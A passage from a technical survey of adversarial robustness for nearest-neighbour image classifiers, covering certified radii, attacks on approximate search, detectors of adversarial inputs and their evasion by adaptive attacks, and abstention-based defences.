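| Both | 41.0% | 45.9% |

These accuracies were measured under the ASK attack, which maximises the loss that the defence trains against, so an attack with a different objective might reduce them further. The defence also did better than standard adversarial training under the two older attacks. It raised the network's own accuracy under a standard gradient attack from 31.7% to 40.4%.

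### The limit set by the network's Lipschitz constant

A network f has Lipschitz constant L if a change δ to the input never moves the features by more than L‖δ‖. If a feature-space classifier keeps its label under every change to the features smaller than R, then no change to the input smaller than R/L can alter the label:

input radius ≥ (feature-space radius) / L.

Suppose the nearest training point with the input's own label is at distance 4 in feature space, and the nearest with another label is at distance 10. By the triangle-inequality certificate, the feature-space radius is at least (10 − 4)/2 = 3. If the network's Lipschitz constant L is 1, the input radius is at least 3. If L is 30, the guarantee is only 0.1. The Lipschitz constants of successive layers multiply, so five layers that each stretch distances by at most a factor of 3 have a combined constant of up to 243, and using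 that bound reduces the guarantee to 0.012.

A large margin in feature space is therefore not enough to guarantee robustness. As with learned distances, scaling up all the features widens the margins without improving the guarantee, because L grows by the same factor.

Sitawarin and Wagner's follow-up measured how much a network's third layer stretches small changes to MNIST images. In the most sensitive direction, the average stretch was 26.24 for the ordinary network and 1.76 for the one adversarially trained against ℓ2 changes. A pixel change of size 0.1 can therefore move the features by about 2.6 in the ordinary network and about 0.18 in the other, which may explain why adversarial training helped k-NN. These figures are averages at test images rather than Lipschitz constants, so they don't bound how far the features can move.

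In their follow-up, Sitawarin and Wagner also used the inequality to certify robustness. They trained an autoencoder (a network that learns to reconstruct its input) with L = 1 in its encoder and ran 1-NN on the outputs of the encoder's layers.

| Where 1-NN searches | Accuracy | Mean certified ℓ2 radius | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 96.8% | 0.957 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
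| First layer | 97.0% | 0.858 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Third layer | 97.5% | 0.430 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Narrowest layer | 97.5% | 0.391 | 26.7% | 0.01% |

Searching for neighbours in deeper layers added less than a point of accuracy and reduced the certified radius by more than half. A network with Lipschitz constant L = 1 can shrink distances but not stretch them, and this one also shrank the gaps between classes. A heuristic attack on the first-layer version needed a mean change of 1.82, about twice the certified radius, so some of the loss in radius may come from the simple certificate. The bisector bound on the features, divided by L, would give a radius at least as large.

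Whatever the feature extractor, this certificate cannot exceed half the pixel distance from the input to the nearest training image with another label, because the distance between the two images in feature space is at most L times their pixel distance. At best, an extractor can bring images of the same class together without bringing different classes closer. The same limit applies to large pretrained vision models and to the small networks in these experiments, so high k-NN accuracy on a model's features is not evidence of robustness to pixel changes.

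### When the search is approximate

Comparing a query with billions of stored vectors takes too long, so large systems use approximate search. Deep k-NN already used locality-sensitive hashing, which draws random hash functions that tend to put similar points in the same bucket. It then compares a query only with the points in its own buckets. For a radius r and a factor c, the usual guarantee is that the search returns a point within cr of the query if some stored point lies within r, and returns nothing if no stored point lies within cr.

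This guarantee holds with high probability for queries that do not depend on the random hash functions. But each answer reveals something about those functions, which an attacker can use to choose the next query. *Efficient Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search* (Andoni, Haris and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 attack by Kapralov and co-workers that makes a standard hashing structure fail after a number of queries that grows only polylogarithmically (as a power of a logarithm). The attack makes the search miss points it should find, so the attacker doesn't need to find a weakness in the classifier.

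Andoni and colleagues give algorithms that stay correct against an attacker with unlimited computing power, who chooses the stored data and then up to Q queries, each based on all the previous answers. The attacker may know the algorithm but not its random choices. There are four approaches:

- Return a uniformly random point from those near the query. This "fair" search reveals little about the hash functions, but it is slow when many more points lie within cr than within r.
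- Split the data into groups, and use about √Q copies of a hashing structure to decide which group holds a near point. Differential privacy, which adds noise to the combined answer, hides each copy's random choices. The search then checks every point in that group.
- Divide the region between r and cr into thin rings and run a fair search on a ring where it should finish quickly, again using differential privacy to hide the choice.
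- Use enough hash functions that, with high probability, the answer is correct for every possible query at once.

For example, with a billion stored binary vectors of 256 entries each, c = 2 and a million queries, the formulas give the following estimates, ignoring constants and logarithms. Work is measured in comparisons between two vectors.

| Method | Work per query | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Standard hashing, no protection | 1,000 | 10¹² |
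| Fair search | 1,000 plus the ratio of points within cr to points within r | 10¹² |
| Groups | 250,000 | 6 × 10¹³ |
| Rings | 84,000 | 8 × 10¹⁶ |
| Correct for every query | 1,000 | 3 × 10¹⁴ |

The ring method is the faster of the two methods that use √Q copies, but it would need an impractical amount of storage here. It suits larger values of c, for which its work per query grows very slowly with the size of the data.

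Even a search that always meets its guarantee can make a classifier less robust. Suppose again that the nearest own-label point is at distance d in feature space and the nearest point with another label is at distance D. After a change of size ε to the features, the own-label point is at most d + ε away and the other at least D − ε. The search can return only own-label points if d + ε is at most r and D − ε is greater than cr. With the best choice of r for that input, this holds for every ε smaller than

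(D − cd)/(1 + c).

For exact search, c is 1 and the formula reduces to (D − d)/2. With d = 4 and D = 10, the certified feature-space radius is 3 for exact search, 2.36 for c = 1.2 and 0.67 for c = 2, and there is no certificate once c reaches 2.5. Dividing by L gives the radius in pixels. The 2026 algorithms protect the search against a querier who learns from its answers, but an attacker who can move an input's features far enough can still change which neighbours are nearest, even if the search returns those neighbours correctly.

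## Detecting adversarial inputs by their neighbours

Detecting an altered input looks easier than classifying it correctly, because a detector only has to flag the input so that the system can reject it or pass it to a person. A detector can examine the input's nearest neighbours. If an attacker has pushed the input across a class boundary, its neighbours may have mixed labels, lie at unusual distances from it or be far from one another.

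### How to score a detector

The detection rate is the share of adversarial inputs that a detector flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered inputs that it flags. Most detectors compute a score and flag every input whose score is above a cutoff, so a lower cutoff raises both rates. Many papers report the AUC, which is the probability that a random adversarial input scores higher than a random unaltered one and is 50% for a detector that guesses.

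When a classifier has a detector, an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the input and the detector accepts it. An evaluation also has to penalise false alarms, since a detector that flags every input stops every attack.

Attacks are usually rare, so even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can flag far more unaltered inputs than attacks. Suppose one input in 10,000 is an attack, and a detector flags 95% of attacks and 1% of unaltered inputs. Out of a million inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 attacks and 9,999 of the 999,900 unaltered inputs, so only 0.94% of the flagged inputs are attacks. For half of the flagged inputs to be attacks, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 10,500.

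A detector with a high AUC can still miss most adversarial inputs at very low false-alarm rates. If the scores of adversarial and unaltered inputs had normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 98.9% would correspond to a detection rate of about 82% at a 1% false-alarm rate, but about 32% at 0.01%.

When testing a detector, the choice of attack matters as much as the choice of score. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) and concluded that the properties those detectors relied on are not intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many failed even when the attacker did not know which defence was in use.

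### Credibility

The credibility score of Deep k-NN is the p-value of the label it predicts. The score is close to 0 when the input's neighbours disagree with that label more than the neighbours of nearly all calibration images disagree with theirs.

Papernot and McDaniel first tested credibility on inputs that belonged to none of the classifier's classes. In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, images of letters had a mean credibility of 6% with a classifier trained on MNIST digits, while the network's mean confidence was 33%. CIFAR-10 photographs had a mean credibility of 15% with a classifier trained on house numbers, while the network's mean confidence was 52%.

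Papernot and McDaniel also measured credibility under the three attacks from their accuracy tests. Most of the adversarial images had credibility below 0.5, whereas the network was often more than 90% confident in its wrong answers to the single-step and iterative attacks. They plotted accuracy against credibility but did not report a detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. A cutoff of 0.5 would be impractical because it could reject up to about half of all unaltered images.

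The cutoff on credibility limits the false-alarm rate. If calibration images and unaltered test images come from the same distribution, the true label's p-value falls below a cutoff t for at most about a fraction t of those test images. Credibility is the largest p-value across all labels, so it falls below t no more often. A cutoff of 0.1 therefore rejects up to about 10% of unaltered images, and a cutoff of 0.01 up to about 1%.

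Sitawarin and Wagner tested a cutoff of 0.1 on MNIST in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*. It lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.83% to 91.15%, yet 28% of adversarial images with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.2 still passed, as did 43% of those with changes of up to 0.3. The classifier mislabels every image when the attack can make changes of up to 0.3, so the system accepted a wrong label on about 43% of the images.

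Sitawarin and Wagner's attack did not try to raise credibility, but credibility rose anyway when the attack made larger changes to the images. The mean credibility of the adversarial images was 0.05 when the ℓ2 changes averaged 2.16 and 0.38 when they averaged 3.38, compared with 0.66 for unaltered images. Larger changes can move an input deeper among the training images of the wrong class, where more of its neighbours belong to that class. Even so, Sitawarin and Wagner judged credibility a better signal than an ordinary network's confidence.

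### Local intrinsic dimensionality

High local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) makes an input's neighbours easy to reorder, and it can also be a sign that the input is adversarial. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) argued that an adversarial input lies slightly off the surface that holds its class, so its neighbours come from several surfaces and together span more dimensions.

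They estimated the LID from the distances r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k to an input's k nearest neighbours:

LID(x) ≈ −1 / [ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ].

If the four nearest distances are 1, 2, 3 and 4, the average logarithm of their ratios to the largest distance is −0.59 and the estimate is 1.7. If they are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.08 and the estimate is 12.5. Neighbours at nearly equal distances give a high estimate. Multiplying every distance by the same factor doesn't change the estimate, so it depends only on the distances relative to one another.

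The detector works as follows:

1. Take a random batch of 100 unaltered training images and pass them and the input through the network.
2. At each layer, estimate the input's LID from its 20 nearest neighbours in the batch (30 for SVHN).
3. Feed the estimates from all the layers to a logistic regression, which Ma and colleagues trained to separate adversarial images from unaltered and randomly noisy ones.

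The next table gives the AUC of this detector and an older one based on kernel density, which measures how crowded an input's surroundings are. The two iterative attacks differ in when they stop.

| Dataset | Detector | Single step | Iterative, stops once fooled | Iterative, fixed steps | Few pixels | Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | LID | 96.9% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92.2% | 99.2% |
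| MNIST | Kernel density | 78.1% | 98.1% | 98.6% | 68.8% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 82.4% | 82.5% | 99.8% | 95.9% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kernel density | 64.9% | 68.4% | 98.7% | 85.8% | 91.4% |
| SVHN | LID | 97.6% | 87.6% | 99.7% | 95.1% | 97.6% |
| SVHN | Kernel density | 70.4% | 77.2% | 99.6% | 86.5% | 87.4% |

On CIFAR-10, a detector trained only on single-step attacks still reached an AUC of 93.3% against the Carlini–Wagner attack. Nearly all the signal came from the last layers of the network.

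Ma and colleagues also ran an adaptive attack on 1,000 images from each dataset, adding the estimated LID to the Carlini–Wagner attack's objective. The attack failed on 100% of the MNIST images, 95.7% of the CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the SVHN images when the detector used only the layer before the output, and on every image when the detector used all layers.

These results did not hold up. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 5% with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.031. The detector accepted 97% of their adversarial images, compared with 98% of unaltered images. They counted the method among seven of nine recent defences whose apparent strength came from obfuscated gradients, which are missing or misleading and so fail to lead an attack to existing adversarial examples. The k-NN vote also makes gradients a poor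 guide for attacks.

The original experiments used default attack settings, including a version of the Carlini–Wagner attack that stops soon after the network's prediction changes. The resulting image lies between two classes, where a high LID is plausible. An image pushed deep into the wrong class probably has neighbours only from that class, so its LID would look normal. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found on MNIST and CIFAR-10 that the method has limits when the attack's confidence level varies. The method was also ineffective against adversarial images made for a different network.

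### Distance to the k-th neighbour

A simpler detector flags an input when its k-th nearest training point is farther away than a cutoff τ. Ma and colleagues give an example in which local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) separates a normal point from an adversarial one but distance does not. The mean distance to 50 neighbours is 0.19 for both points, but the LID estimate is 1.53 for the normal point and 4.36 for the adversarial one.

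By the triangle inequality, moving an input by a distance t changes the distance to its k-th neighbour by at most t. A detector that raises an alarm when the k-th neighbour is farther than τ therefore misses every change smaller than τ − s, where s is the neighbour's distance before the attack. Suppose a typical MNIST image has its k-th neighbour at ℓ2 distance 6, and the defender sets τ to 8 to keep false alarms rare. Every change smaller than 2 then goes undetected, and the smallest change that fools 1-NN on MNIST averages about 1.5.

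Distances between network features behave differently from pixel distances, because a small change to the pixels can move the features a long way. Cohen, Sapiro and Giryes (2019), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples Using Influence Functions and Nearest Neighbors*, combined feature distances with influence functions, which estimate how much each training image contributed to a prediction. For a normal input, the most helpful training images tend to be among its nearest neighbours in feature space, but this match is much weaker for an adversarial input. Their detector uses the ranks and distances of the helpful images, and they report state-of-the-art results for six attacks on three datasets. Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, attached a k-NN detector to the layers of an adversarially trained network.

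An attacker can try to evade a detector that relies on feature distance by including that distance in the attack. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) tests this on CIFAR-10 with a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which compares an input's features with the distribution of unaltered ones. Unlike the usual attack, the paper's attack changes an image as much as possible (an ℓ2 distance of about 12) while the network keeps the same label. The detector flagged 100% of these images when the attacker ignored it, but none once the attacker added a small penalty on the feature distance, and at least 99% of the attacks still succeeded. This detector does not search for neighbours, but the distance to a k-th neighbour also has a usable gradient almost everywhere, so an attacker can add it to the attack in the same way.

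### Graphs of neighbours

Graph-based detectors also use the links between an input's neighbours. Suppose an unaltered image has six neighbours that are all close to one another, so all 15 possible pairs are linked. An adversarial image between two classes might have three neighbours in each class, so only the three pairs within each class are linked, six of the 15 in total.

*MARGIN* (2017) builds a graph in which each node is an adversarial or harmless example, and edges join neighbours in the latent space of the network under attack. Scores that used this graph separated the two groups much better than the same kinds of score did without it. The attacker in this experiment targeted the network, not the graph. In the six-neighbour example, an attacker who moves the image until all six neighbours come from the wrong class also restores all 15 links.

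*Be Your Own Neighborhood* (2024) compares an input with neighbours that are altered copies of it, such as crops, instead of training images. *GraphRectify* (2026) proposes a graph-based way to transfer detectors from one neural network to another.

### Newer signals in feature space

Recent detectors still compare an input with stored features but change what they measure. *KoALA* (2025) stores the average feature vector of each class and finds the closest one by KL divergence (a measure of how two distributions differ) and again by ℓ0 distance, which counts differing coordinates. It flags the input if the two results disagree. The two measures respond to different kinds of change, so the detector catches an attack that changes the closest class under only one of them. But if an attacker can bring the features close enough to a wrong class's average, both measures pick that class and the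 input isn't flagged.

*GradID* (2025) applies intrinsic dimension to the gradients of a network's loss with respect to its parameters. It predicts that these gradients have a lower intrinsic dimension for adversarial inputs than for natural ones. Ma and colleagues expected the opposite for features.

Neither argument is evidence that a detector is robust to an attacker who knows how it works. The LID detector passed its first adaptive test but failed months later, so detection scores for a new signal mean little until it has been tested against strong adaptive attacks.

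### How much a reject option can add

Rejecting inputs helps in principle, and the gain can be calculated for 1-NN. Ordinary 1-NN has a certified radius of (D − d)/2, where d and D are again the distances to the nearest own-label and opposing points. Suppose the classifier rejects any input whose nearest training point is farther away than τ. An attacker then has to bring the input within τ of an opposing point to get a wrong label accepted, which takes a change of at least D − τ.

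With d = 4 and D = 10, ordinary 1-NN has a certified radius of 3. A cutoff of τ = 5 raises this to 5, and τ = 4 raises it to 6. A smaller cutoff would reject the unaltered input, so rejection can at most double the radius, from (D − d)/2 to D − d. It adds almost nothing when d and D are nearly equal, as they often are for CIFAR-10 pixels.

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that the same factor of two applies to detectors in general. Given a detector that is robust to changes of size ε, he constructed a classifier that is robust to changes of size ε/2. One way to see why this works:

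1. Take an input that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2 from an unaltered image.
2. Search everything within ε/2 of that input for a point that the detector accepts. The search must succeed, because the unaltered image is one such point.
3. Output the label of the accepted point. It lies within ε of the unaltered image, and the detector accepts no wrongly labelled point that close, so the label is correct.

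The search would take far too long to run, but the classifier is still useful for checking claims about detectors because it needs no more training data than the detector did. Tramèr applied it to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than the state of the art. Those claims could be true, but it is more likely that the detectors were tested against weak attacks.

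### Abstaining when features can move any distance

In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) describe a setting where a reject option makes a much larger difference. They assume that a small change to an image can move its features arbitrarily far, but only within a random subspace that the attacker does not choose. In the simplest case, the subspace is a random line through the input's features. The attacker knows the network, the line and the true label, and can pick any point on the line.

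Balcan and colleagues proved that any classifier that must always answer has at least one class for which this attacker succeeds on nearly all inputs with probability close to 1/2 or more. The proof uses a ball so large that the data lie near its centre. At least one label covers at most half of the ball, so moving in a random direction from an input with that label leads to a different label at least about half the time.

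Their classifier first deletes every training point that has a differently labelled point within a distance σ in feature space. It then gives an input the label of the nearest remaining point if that point is within a distance τ of the input, and abstains otherwise.

For n training points, N features and a random subspace of dimension s, they proved that with σ = 0 the chance of a wrong answer under attack is at most

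n · ( cτ / (D√(1 − s/N)) )^(N−s),

where D is the distance to the nearest opposing training point and c is a constant. The bound assumes that τ is much smaller than D√(1 − s/N). For a single line, the attack works only if the line passes within τ of an opposing point. If that point is at distance 2τ, the probability is 1/3 with two features, 13% with three and about 0.06% with ten. With 512 features and 50,000 opposing points at that distance, the total probability is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰.

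Another theorem shows that if balls of radius τ/2, each containing enough probability mass, cover all but a fraction δ of every class, then with enough training data the classifier abstains on at most a fraction δ of unaltered inputs.

The experiment used 512-dimensional features of CIFAR-10 images from a network trained to bring images of the same class together. Balcan and colleagues computed exactly the best attack along a random line. Abstentions do not count as errors in the table.

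| Classifier | Error, unaltered | Abstains, unaltered | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, always answers | 5.6% | 0% | 100% |
| τ = 3, no deletion | 5.7% | 0% | 60.5% |
| τ = 2, no deletion | 5.7% | 0% | 33.4% |
| τ = 3, σ = 3 | 1.9% | 10.6% | 2.8% |
| τ = 2, σ = 2 | 4.1% | 3.3% | 4.8% |

When no training points are deleted, the error under attack is far above the theoretical bound, so the assumption that τ is much smaller than D must be false for many images. Deleting training points near other classes restores most of the protection. When the network was trained without labels, the classifier with τ = 2 and σ = 2 had an error of 3.1% under attack, but it abstained on 49.9% of unaltered images.

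The guarantee depends on the attacker being confined to a random subspace. Balcan and colleagues extended it to subspaces that are not uniformly random, but the bound grows in proportion to κ, the limit on how concentrated the attacker's distribution of subspaces can be. The theorem gives no protection against an attacker who optimises the pixels to move the features towards a chosen class, as the attacks on feature-space k-NN do. The attacker can also make the classifier abstain on almost any input by moving its features far from all the training points. The error under attack excludes these abstentions, even though rejecting an input can delay a payment or stop a vehicle.
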